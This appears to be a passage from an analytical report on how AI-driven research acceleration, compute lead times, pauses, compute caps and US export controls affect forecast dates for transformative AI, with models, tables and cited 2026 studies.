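AI can increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring can. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour a doubling would take. Growth in training compute contributes part of overall progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms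 must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiment compute and labour matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, which brings Cotra's estimate for today to around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from labour alone rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model is one of these. It may have described 2019 to 2025 well, when research labour grew slowly, but it would not have predicted the past year at Anthropic.

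The version that includes labour can fit that year. If effective labour rises tenfold in a year, roughly the increase Cotra infers, its formula implies that halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by between a quarter and a third. But this assumes that AI labour doesn't depend on compute. Slower compute growth would also mean fewer and less capable AI researchers, so the real effect is probably larger. Davidson still finds it plausible that experiment compute becomes a bottleneck later, and notes that some algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training.

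The steady trends at the start of the derivation are also in doubt. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the time horizon. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem to be the cause. If growth in the time horizon sped up while growth in compute did not, the ratio between the two growth rates was not constant. A forecast that uses the average ratio from before 2025 would then start from a trend that is too slow.

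So the rule that halving one halves the other could be wrong in either direction. Faster growth of AI labour makes compute growth matter less, and diminishing returns make it matter more. The sign of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### What the measured horizons show now

By the end of 2025, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) extends the 2019–2025 trend to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

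Going from 12-hour tasks to one-month tasks takes just under four doublings. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach one-month tasks in about May 2028. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which would move the date to spring 2027. Starting from the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, would push that back only to August 2027. If the faster trend holds, AI will be able to do one-month tasks before the original projection has compute growth slowing, so most of the four-year delay would disappear for these tasks and fall on harder milestones instead.

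Nobody can check this closely with the tests that produced the trend. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a work-month is ten times that long. By November, METR was describing research-relevant capabilities as harder to measure even as they improved rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

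The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, that would move the date of any milestone by about eight months. If horizons grew half as fast, it would move the date by about 17 months.

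*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a problem for the power law. In its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the two-to-30-minute range overstates how much each doubling of compute adds to the time horizon on longer tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as the model requires.

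Benchmark time horizons may also overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons at 80% reliability with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. That gap is about five doublings, or three years if horizons double every seven months. If transformative AI requires long tasks in messy real work, it is further away than the benchmark trend suggests, and a slowdown in compute growth would affect more of the remaining progress.

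### Compute growth may slow without any policy

OpenAI chose its own plans, and the slowdown in the original projection involves no law or treaty. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow anyway, because bigger expansions have longer lead times, meaning the wait between planning a project and deploying the model. Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once when they don't know what it will earn. They pay for one step and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next.

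| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

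According to Epoch AI, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. These delays accumulate because each step can begin only after the results of the previous one are in. If OpenAI's recent growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive in about 2030, or about 2035 after allowing for lead times.

This applies to a company's total stock of compute. A developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by giving training a bigger share of that stock, and Epoch AI thought that training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two. In the model, C would then grow faster than E, so the assumption of constant shares would not hold for a time, and growth in compute for experiments would slow first.

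Lead times can also change. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years. Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be half as large as it estimates, and its figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

Money has become less of a constraint on compute growth in 2026, but physical supply remains tight. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). However, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that supply covers only about 70% of demand, and the chip designer Broadcom said that land, power and buildings determine when new capacity opens (鲍 and 张, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*). In July 2026,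 OpenAI announced a data centre in Georgia that will receive its 3.2 gigawatts of electricity in stages between 2028 and 2032 (秦, 2026, *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*). This fits well with long lead times, since companies can pay for faster growth than Epoch AI expected but still have to wait for the new capacity.

### Measuring a policy against the market's path

A slowdown caused by lead times or cautious investors is not deliberate, so T0, the arrival date without the policy, should already account for it. D is only the delay that the policy adds.

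Suppose a milestone would arrive in month 60 if compute growth never changed. Lead times reduce growth to two thirds of the old rate from month 24, which moves arrival to month 78. If a government also caps growth at half the old rate from month 24, the milestone arrives in month 96. Compared with the old trend, the cap seems to cause a delay of 36 months, but it adds only 18, because lead times alone would have caused the other 18. A cap at two thirds of the old rate would have no effect, although someone using the old trend as the baseline would attribute an 18-month delay to it.

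Forecasters can also underestimate how much a cap would delay transformative AI. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's 2025 plan would have expected slow compute growth after 2028 and concluded that a cap would hardly matter. If companies now add compute faster than they would have under that plan, the same cap prevents more growth and causes a longer delay.

A cap can also reduce uncertainty about the date. Suppose the milestone would arrive in month 48 on the old trend, and that from month 24 the market is equally likely to sustain full growth or only half. The milestone then arrives in month 48 or month 72. If the government caps growth at half from month 24, it arrives in month 72 either way. The mean arrival date moves from month 60 to month 72, and the uncertainty that came from the market disappears. However, uncertainty about how much compute the milestone requires now has a larger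 effect on the date, because each extra doubling takes twice as long as it would at full growth.

Lead times limit how soon some policies can take effect. A rule against new data centres would leave existing ones running, and if it also spared those already under construction, it might not slow compute growth for one to three years. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, such a rule would come too late to change the median date for that milestone and would mainly delay it in scenarios where progress is slower than they expect. To slow compute growth sooner, a government would have to restrict chips already running or about to be delivered.

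## What caps, cuts and pauses do once AI speeds up its own research

A restriction on chips that companies already run takes effect at once, so it can still matter if a Superhuman AI Researcher is only a year away. By then AI is doing much of the research, so a company that loses chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems to do research, which changes how long a delay the restriction causes.

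### The compute-bottleneck dispute

A software-only singularity, which forecasters also call a software intelligence explosion, would need no additional chips. Whether it can happen depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, with chips running the best AI able to replace people on each task that has been automated. It leaves experiments out of the model but notes that a shortage of compute for them could still hold back progress.

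Sceptics think a cap on chips would still slow AI progress once AI speeds up its own research. They argue that better planning gets more useful experiments out of each chip, but only up to a point. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find while the supply of experiments stays fixed, so progress slows.

Economists have a formula for this kind of limit, which the research group Forethought sets out and then disputes in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

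V = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here V is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all relative to today. The constant ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is zero, more labour always helps. If ρ is negative and compute stays at today's level, speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, no matter how many AI researchers a company adds or how clever they are.

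Epoch AI has argued for the sceptical view using an estimate from American manufacturing, where ρ is about −0.4. That gives a ceiling of just under six times today's speed. Estimates from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. The table shows the speed the formula gives for different amounts of labour.

| ρ | 12 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
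| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 31.6 | no limit |

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase in productivity. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, contrasts this with a doubling of overall progress and concludes that faster coding just leaves researchers waiting for the computing cluster instead. The table suggests that the contrast is weak evidence for that conclusion. Cotra's estimate that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast fits any ρ between about −0.8 and −0.2, and those two values imply speed ceilings of 2.4 and 32 times respectively. Even with no bottleneck, twelve times the labour would make progress only 3.5 times as fast. Predictions based on different values of ρ differ greatly for a thousandfold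 increase in labour, which no company has yet reached.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero than the economic estimates. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods also find weaker bottlenecks, probably because firms reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and AIs doing research could reorganise their work in days.

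The most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow without more chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Forethought responds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though companies can run far fewer experiments near that size than they could ten years ago.

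The dispute is largely about that point. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on AI companies to estimate how easily compute and labour replace each other. Their baseline model found that they do so easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution, which would put the ceiling at today's speed. Taken literally, the second result is a strong bottleneck view of the kind Davidson says the past year at Anthropic rules out. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the data behind both results are thin.

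In 2025, Forethought estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. It expected bottlenecks to matter mainly in the later stages. METR's more recent evidence that AI labour is already speeding up research supports the upper half of that range, but provides little information about the later stages.

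The dispute over whether experiments are the bottleneck matters more for the date forecast without a slowdown than for the effect of a cut. If a company loses nine tenths of its chips when AI labour is abundant and experiments are the bottleneck, the formula gives a tenfold slowdown in research. If there is no bottleneck and the company somehow kept all its AI researchers, research would slow 3.2-fold. But the AI researchers also run on the lost chips, and if their number falls tenfold too, the formula again gives a tenfold slowdown. In practice, research slows by less than that, because running ten times as many experiments has never produced ten times as much knowledge.

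### A tenfold cut in compute

A July 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model estimated that cutting a company's research compute tenfold would make AI progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

Most models of AI progress can't represent a sudden cut properly. They multiply software efficiency by all the training compute a company has ever used, as the model of Whitfill and colleagues does with A × C. That works for a change in growth rates. For a sudden cut it leaves two options, and both give wrong answers:

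- Cut the accumulated total tenfold. The company's best AI then instantly becomes much less capable, although the company still has the model. This overstates the slowdown.
- Keep the total and let it grow more slowly. Each new algorithm then improves the result of training runs that finished years ago, at no cost. Progress falls by about half or less, which understates the slowdown.

The July analysis treats training compute as a flow. Let P be the amount of training computation a company performs per year, S its software efficiency and E the effective compute accumulated in its best model. Then

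dE/dt = P × S.

A better algorithm makes every later computation worth more but changes nothing about earlier ones. Software improves according to

growth of S = research effort / S^b,

where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Right after the cut, E grows at a tenth of its former rate. Software keeps improving, so the rate partly recovers, until E and S grow equally fast. The slowdown factor N is how many times longer it then takes to get from one capability level to the next. It follows from comparing the two companies at the same capability:

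1. The restricted company has a tenth of the training flow. If its software is m times as efficient as the other company's was at that level, its capability grows 10/m times more slowly, so N = 10/m.
2. Its research effort is n times smaller, and because its software is already more advanced, its next ideas are m^b times harder to find. Its software therefore improves n × m^b times more slowly, so N = n × m^b.
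3. Replacing m with 10/N gives N = n × (10/N)^b, and therefore

N = (n × 10^b)^(1/(1+b)).

With n = 2.5 and b = 1, the restricted company needs software twice as efficient to reach each level, so N is 5, whether calculated as 10/2 or 2.5 × 2. In general, N lies between n and 10. If ideas don't get harder to find, the slowdown equals the fall in research effort. If they get harder very quickly, better software can't make up for the missing chips, and the slowdown approaches tenfold.

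N is fairly sensitive to both n and b. With n at 2.5, increasing b from 0.5 to 2 raises N from 4.0 to 6.3. With b at 1, doubling n to 5 raises N to 7.1. Most of the published interval comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. Another important input, the effect of experiment compute on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. With the model's median settings, N is between 5.2 and 6 across capability levels, and about 5 if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder.

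The model treats all training as one continuous run, which if anything makes the estimate too low. Real developers sometimes have to start training again from nothing, and that would be very slow for the restricted company, which has a tenth of the chips.

The factor of six is the slowdown from a cut followed by a freeze, relative to a freeze alone. Progress that would take 12 months on a fixed stock of chips would take about six years after the cut, with a range of three and a half to eight years. The slowdown is larger relative to a company whose compute keeps growing. Such a restriction multiplies the time remaining, as the halved pace does in case (e). The estimate doesn't cover a cut after which the company may keep adding chips.

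### Limits on how companies use their chips

The main American proposals of 2026 leave the chips running and change what companies use them for. In August, the AI Futures Project set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*:

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, for example because they have to spend all their compute on outside customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. About 5% remains for making AI more capable.
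- **An age limit.** Companies may use AI for research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government sets a monthly maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe.

The publication requirement is meant to make the safety share enforceable. A regulator can rarely tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that has to publish everything gains little from using that compute for capabilities research, because its competitors get the results too. A company could also get around the customer share by having a customer generate training data and then buying it, so the AI Futures Project would ban both buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data.

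Requiring a company to use a minimum amount of compute for safety research doesn't necessarily delay AI capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, safety and capabilities. In this model, the extra safety compute changes the capability dates only if it is taken from capabilities research rather than from customers.

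In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting capabilities research directly. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Capabilities research covers anything that makes AI more capable, including experiments, training, data generation and the AI assistants that help with them. It also covers serving customers if the company later trains on their data. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

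The estimate depends on how much compute companies now spend on capabilities, how fast their compute grows, and whether the cap starts on time. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that spending slightly more than fourfold. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, 15% of it will provide as much compute after 12.6 months as 64% provides today. From then on, the company has at least as much research compute as an unrestricted company had 12.6 months earlier, plus whatever it learned in the meantime. The cap therefore can't delay any milestone by more than 12.6 months, provided that total compute keeps growing at that rate.

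A fourfold cut in compute can delay progress by one year while a tenfold cut makes it six times slower, because the tenfold estimate assumes that compute never grows back. If a regulator limits compute to a fixed percentage of a growing total, the limit has less effect as the total grows. A regulator who wants a longer delay has to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

Besides compute, limits could target perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on this measure. Developers would agree not to train models that predict better than a set level until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers can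 game the measure.

### Why a 12-month pause delays arrival by less than 12 months

During a pause on research, companies usually keep installing chips, and when it ends they have more of them than when it began. A simple model by the economist Li Gan shows how much this matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan follows a single developer from Automated Coder to TED-AI, a period called takeoff. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 according to

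dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε.

K is the developer's total compute, x is the share it spends on capabilities research, and φ(F) is how much the current AI speeds up research. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, (x × K)^ε, doubles every year. Without restrictions, takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

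Whatever φ is, the developer needs the same total amount of research capacity, added up over time, to get from 0 to 1. For a 12-month pause that begins in month s, this gives an arrival month T that satisfies

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12).

How strongly AI speeds up its own research does not affect the result. The dates below were calculated for this report from Gan's illustrative equations, and Gan does not report them. The last column shows how many months it takes to get from the capability an unrestricted developer has in month 15, about halfway up the scale, to the end of takeoff.

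| Restriction | End of takeoff (month) | Delay (months) | Months from halfway to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Research share cut tenfold from the start | 33.1 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| Research share cut tenfold from month 15 | 23.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Nine-month age limit on research models | about 25.5 | about 7.5 | about 6 |

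A pause at the start delays TED-AI by about five months. All 18 months of research remain when it ends, but research capacity has doubled by then, so the developer finishes the work in 11.2 months. A pause from month 15 delays TED-AI by about 10.6 months, because only three months of research remain, and finishing them in 1.6 months saves only 1.4 months.

The size of the rebound depends on what happens to compute during the pause. The early pause would delay TED-AI by 8.4 months if compute grew at half its usual rate for those 12 months, and by the full 12 if it didn't grow at all. Investors might well fund fewer chips for companies that can't improve their products. But the model leaves out the new ideas people would still have during a pause, which would shorten the delay.

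A regulator can also prevent the rebound after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a developer who starts a year late can follow the unrestricted path exactly, one year behind, by spending an eighth of its compute on research instead of half. If the regulator lifts the pause but holds the research share at an eighth, every milestone arrives 12 months late.

Without such a limit, a longer pause lets more chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which combines a pause on software progress with a large build-up of compute. If the deal broke down, that compute would make the intelligence explosion far faster. In Gan's equations, a five-year pause with uninterrupted chip growth would shorten the 18-month takeoff to about one month. The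 equations are unreliable that far from their starting point, but the direction of the effect is clear.

### Gradual limits or a pause

The early pause in the table delays TED-AI by five months but shortens the second half of takeoff from 3.0 months to 2.2. If the time just before dangerous capabilities is the most valuable, that pause makes things slightly worse. The June 2026 essay by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes this its main argument for gradual limits. Preparation is most useful in a critical window, when AI is capable enough to study the danger and help with defences but isn't yet very dangerous. A short pause before the window doesn't lengthen it, and the rebound may shorten it. Nobody knows exactly when the window will come, so a government would do better with a limit it can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

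A tenfold cut in the research share starting in month 15 produces almost the same arrival date as the early pause, but it leaves 8.1 months for the second half of takeoff. A forecast of the arrival date alone would not show this difference.

felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below it, and a separate cap on individual training runs. The main target is research compute because final training runs use only about a tenth of it. The tax lets some pressure escape, since companies will pay more as AI becomes more valuable, but for the same reason it slows them less and less. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers adjusting the speed to halting and then resuming in a worse position. He adds that no one has worked out what pacing would involve, and expects policymakers to reach for a flawed version if nobody does.

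Full catch-up after a pause is unlikely, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues, because better AI attracts researchers and money, which produce further progress, and a pause interrupts that loop. The essay places the likely outcome somewhere between full catch-up and simply resuming at the old rate. Gan's equations also give an intermediate result, with 5.2 months of delay out of 12.

Gradual limits can also miss the critical window, the second half of takeoff. A tenfold cut from the start delays TED-AI by 15 months but adds only about one month to that half. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own minimum shares also gain most of their time at relatively low capability. A pause from month 15 adds 13.6 months to the second half, so the timing of a restriction matters more than whether it is gradual. The argument for gradual limits is strongest where a government can't tell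 how far takeoff has progressed.

A pause is also much simpler to enforce. Auditors only have to check that no one is training or improving frontier models, whereas a cap requires them to classify every computing job. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. If takeoff begins in 2027, a crude measure that starts promptly could easily gain more time than a refined one that starts a year later.

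A minimum age of nine months for the models used in AI research does little at first. It slows research most when AI is improving fastest, because nine-month-old models are then furthest behind the newest ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, using the cap for its immediate effect and the minimum age for its later effect.

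### How each restriction changes the spread

Forecasters don't know how long an unrestricted takeoff would last, and restrictions affect short and long takeoffs differently. The table applies Gan's equations to three possible takeoff lengths, with research capacity still doubling every year. All figures are in months.

| Unrestricted takeoff | Delay from a 12-month pause at the start | Delay from a tenfold cut in research share |
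| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| 18 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 18.4 |

The early pause delays fast takeoffs most, because they leave little time for the extra chips to make up the loss. It lengthens the shortest takeoff from 6 months to 15 and the longest from 36 to 38, which narrows the range from 30 months to 23. The tenfold cut delays slow takeoffs most and widens the range to 40 months. It delays takeoff by at most about 20 months, the time compute takes to grow tenfold.

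A pause that is certain to happen at the start of takeoff therefore moves the median later and narrows the spread. A cut in the research share that is equally certain moves the median further but widens the spread. The age limit should act like the pause. The AI Futures Project expects the age limit to have its largest effect where takeoff is fast, and thinks that people who doubt a rapid takeoff could therefore accept it, since by their own forecast they would give up little.

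## Whose arrival date export controls move

American export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the caps and pauses described so far, which restrict the companies that are furthest ahead, the controls restrict a country that is behind, since the most capable models come from American companies. They could therefore delay transformative AI in China but hardly change when it first arrives anywhere. Anyone asking how much export controls delay transformative AI has to specify which of those two dates they mean.

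### First arrival and arrival in China

Let T_US and T_C be the dates on which American and Chinese developers reach the milestone. If nobody else is close, the first arrival anywhere is the earlier of the two:

T_first = min(T_US, T_C).

Delaying T_C changes T_first only in futures where China would otherwise have arrived first. Suppose, for illustration, that China trails by six months on average, and that the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months. China then arrives first in 16% of futures, by about three months on average. If controls took China out of the race completely and American companies carried on as before, the mean date of first arrival would be half a month later. With an average American lead of three months instead of six, it would be 1.2 months later.

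Export controls directly affect when China develops transformative AI. They can change the date of the first arrival anywhere by much only if they change what American developers do. Chips that China can't buy may go to those developers, which would bring the first arrival sooner. A bigger lead also lets them slow down, which would delay it if they did. Controls may also make the two countries race more or less intensely. The size of these effects depends on how far controls actually hold China back.

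### How long a rule takes to affect AI models

A ban on chip sales probably takes one to two years to affect a country's AI models. Chips that arrived before the ban keep running, and buyers would have needed 6 to 12 months to obtain and install new ones. Developers would then have needed another 6 to 18 months to train a model on the new chips and prepare it for release.

A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, because even without the ban the buyer would have needed time to build a production line. The best-known case is the ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and China has been unable to buy them since 2019. By about 2023 the lack of them was clearly holding back SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says SMIC's process has lower yields and worse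 performance than the leading one, and forecasts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

| What the government restricts | Rough time until AI models are affected |
| --- | --- |
| Computing rented abroad | months |
| Chip sales | 1–2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory, chip-design software | between chips and machines |
| Chipmaking machines | about 5 years |

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a new ban on chipmaking machines would come far too late to affect it, and a new ban on chips would delay China only if progress is slower than that. New controls therefore mostly push back the later half of the dates forecast for China. The controls that matter for 2027 are the ones the United States has been adding since October 2022, along with anything that cuts off China's access to rented computing.

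Renting chips abroad has been the main gap in those controls. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information on how Chinese developers obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the usual choice for training frontier models. Some got them from smugglers, but renting chips in data centres outside China became more popular after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way, and that computing was vital for training its Kimi K3 model this summer.

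A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the details. Exporters need a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. Officials think buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand pass chips on to China, so chip shipments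 to those countries also need a licence unless the customer is American.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule has already led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

Beijing caused part of China's chip shortage. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China, but the Chinese government had already been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones. If Beijing would have kept those chips out anyway, the resulting delay isn't an effect of American policy.

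The domestic substitutes come mainly from Huawei, and there are too few of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei shelved plans in September to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. The chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western ones.

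Even large-scale smuggling of memory could leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts, limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produces, it would reach about 11%.

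### Nine times the compute, about three months ahead

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026). Estimates from 2025 are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* puts the US share of total compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one.

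China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, but they fit the view that China's main shortage is of chips, which the controls restrict.

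Evidence from one site supports this. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can supply to computers. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the interval is only about 12%. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

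The compute gap between American and Chinese companies is smaller than the gap between the two countries, because more American companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The ratio varies a lot by company. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

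The best models are much closer than any of these ratios suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model, which anyone can download, and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

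Open models are further behind on other measures. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released. The American lead at the true frontier may therefore be longer than three months, but it would have to be several times longer to match the lead in compute.

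Some of the mismatch comes from comparing a ratio with a length of time. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, a ninefold advantage equals about 21 months of growth and a 3.5-fold advantage equals 12. The remaining question about companies is why a 12-month gap in compute produces a gap of only three to six months in capability.

According to RAND, part of the answer is that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a Chinese company can concentrate what it has on one strong model. The company then runs fewer experiments and has less compute to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American ones.

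### What a follower gets from the leader

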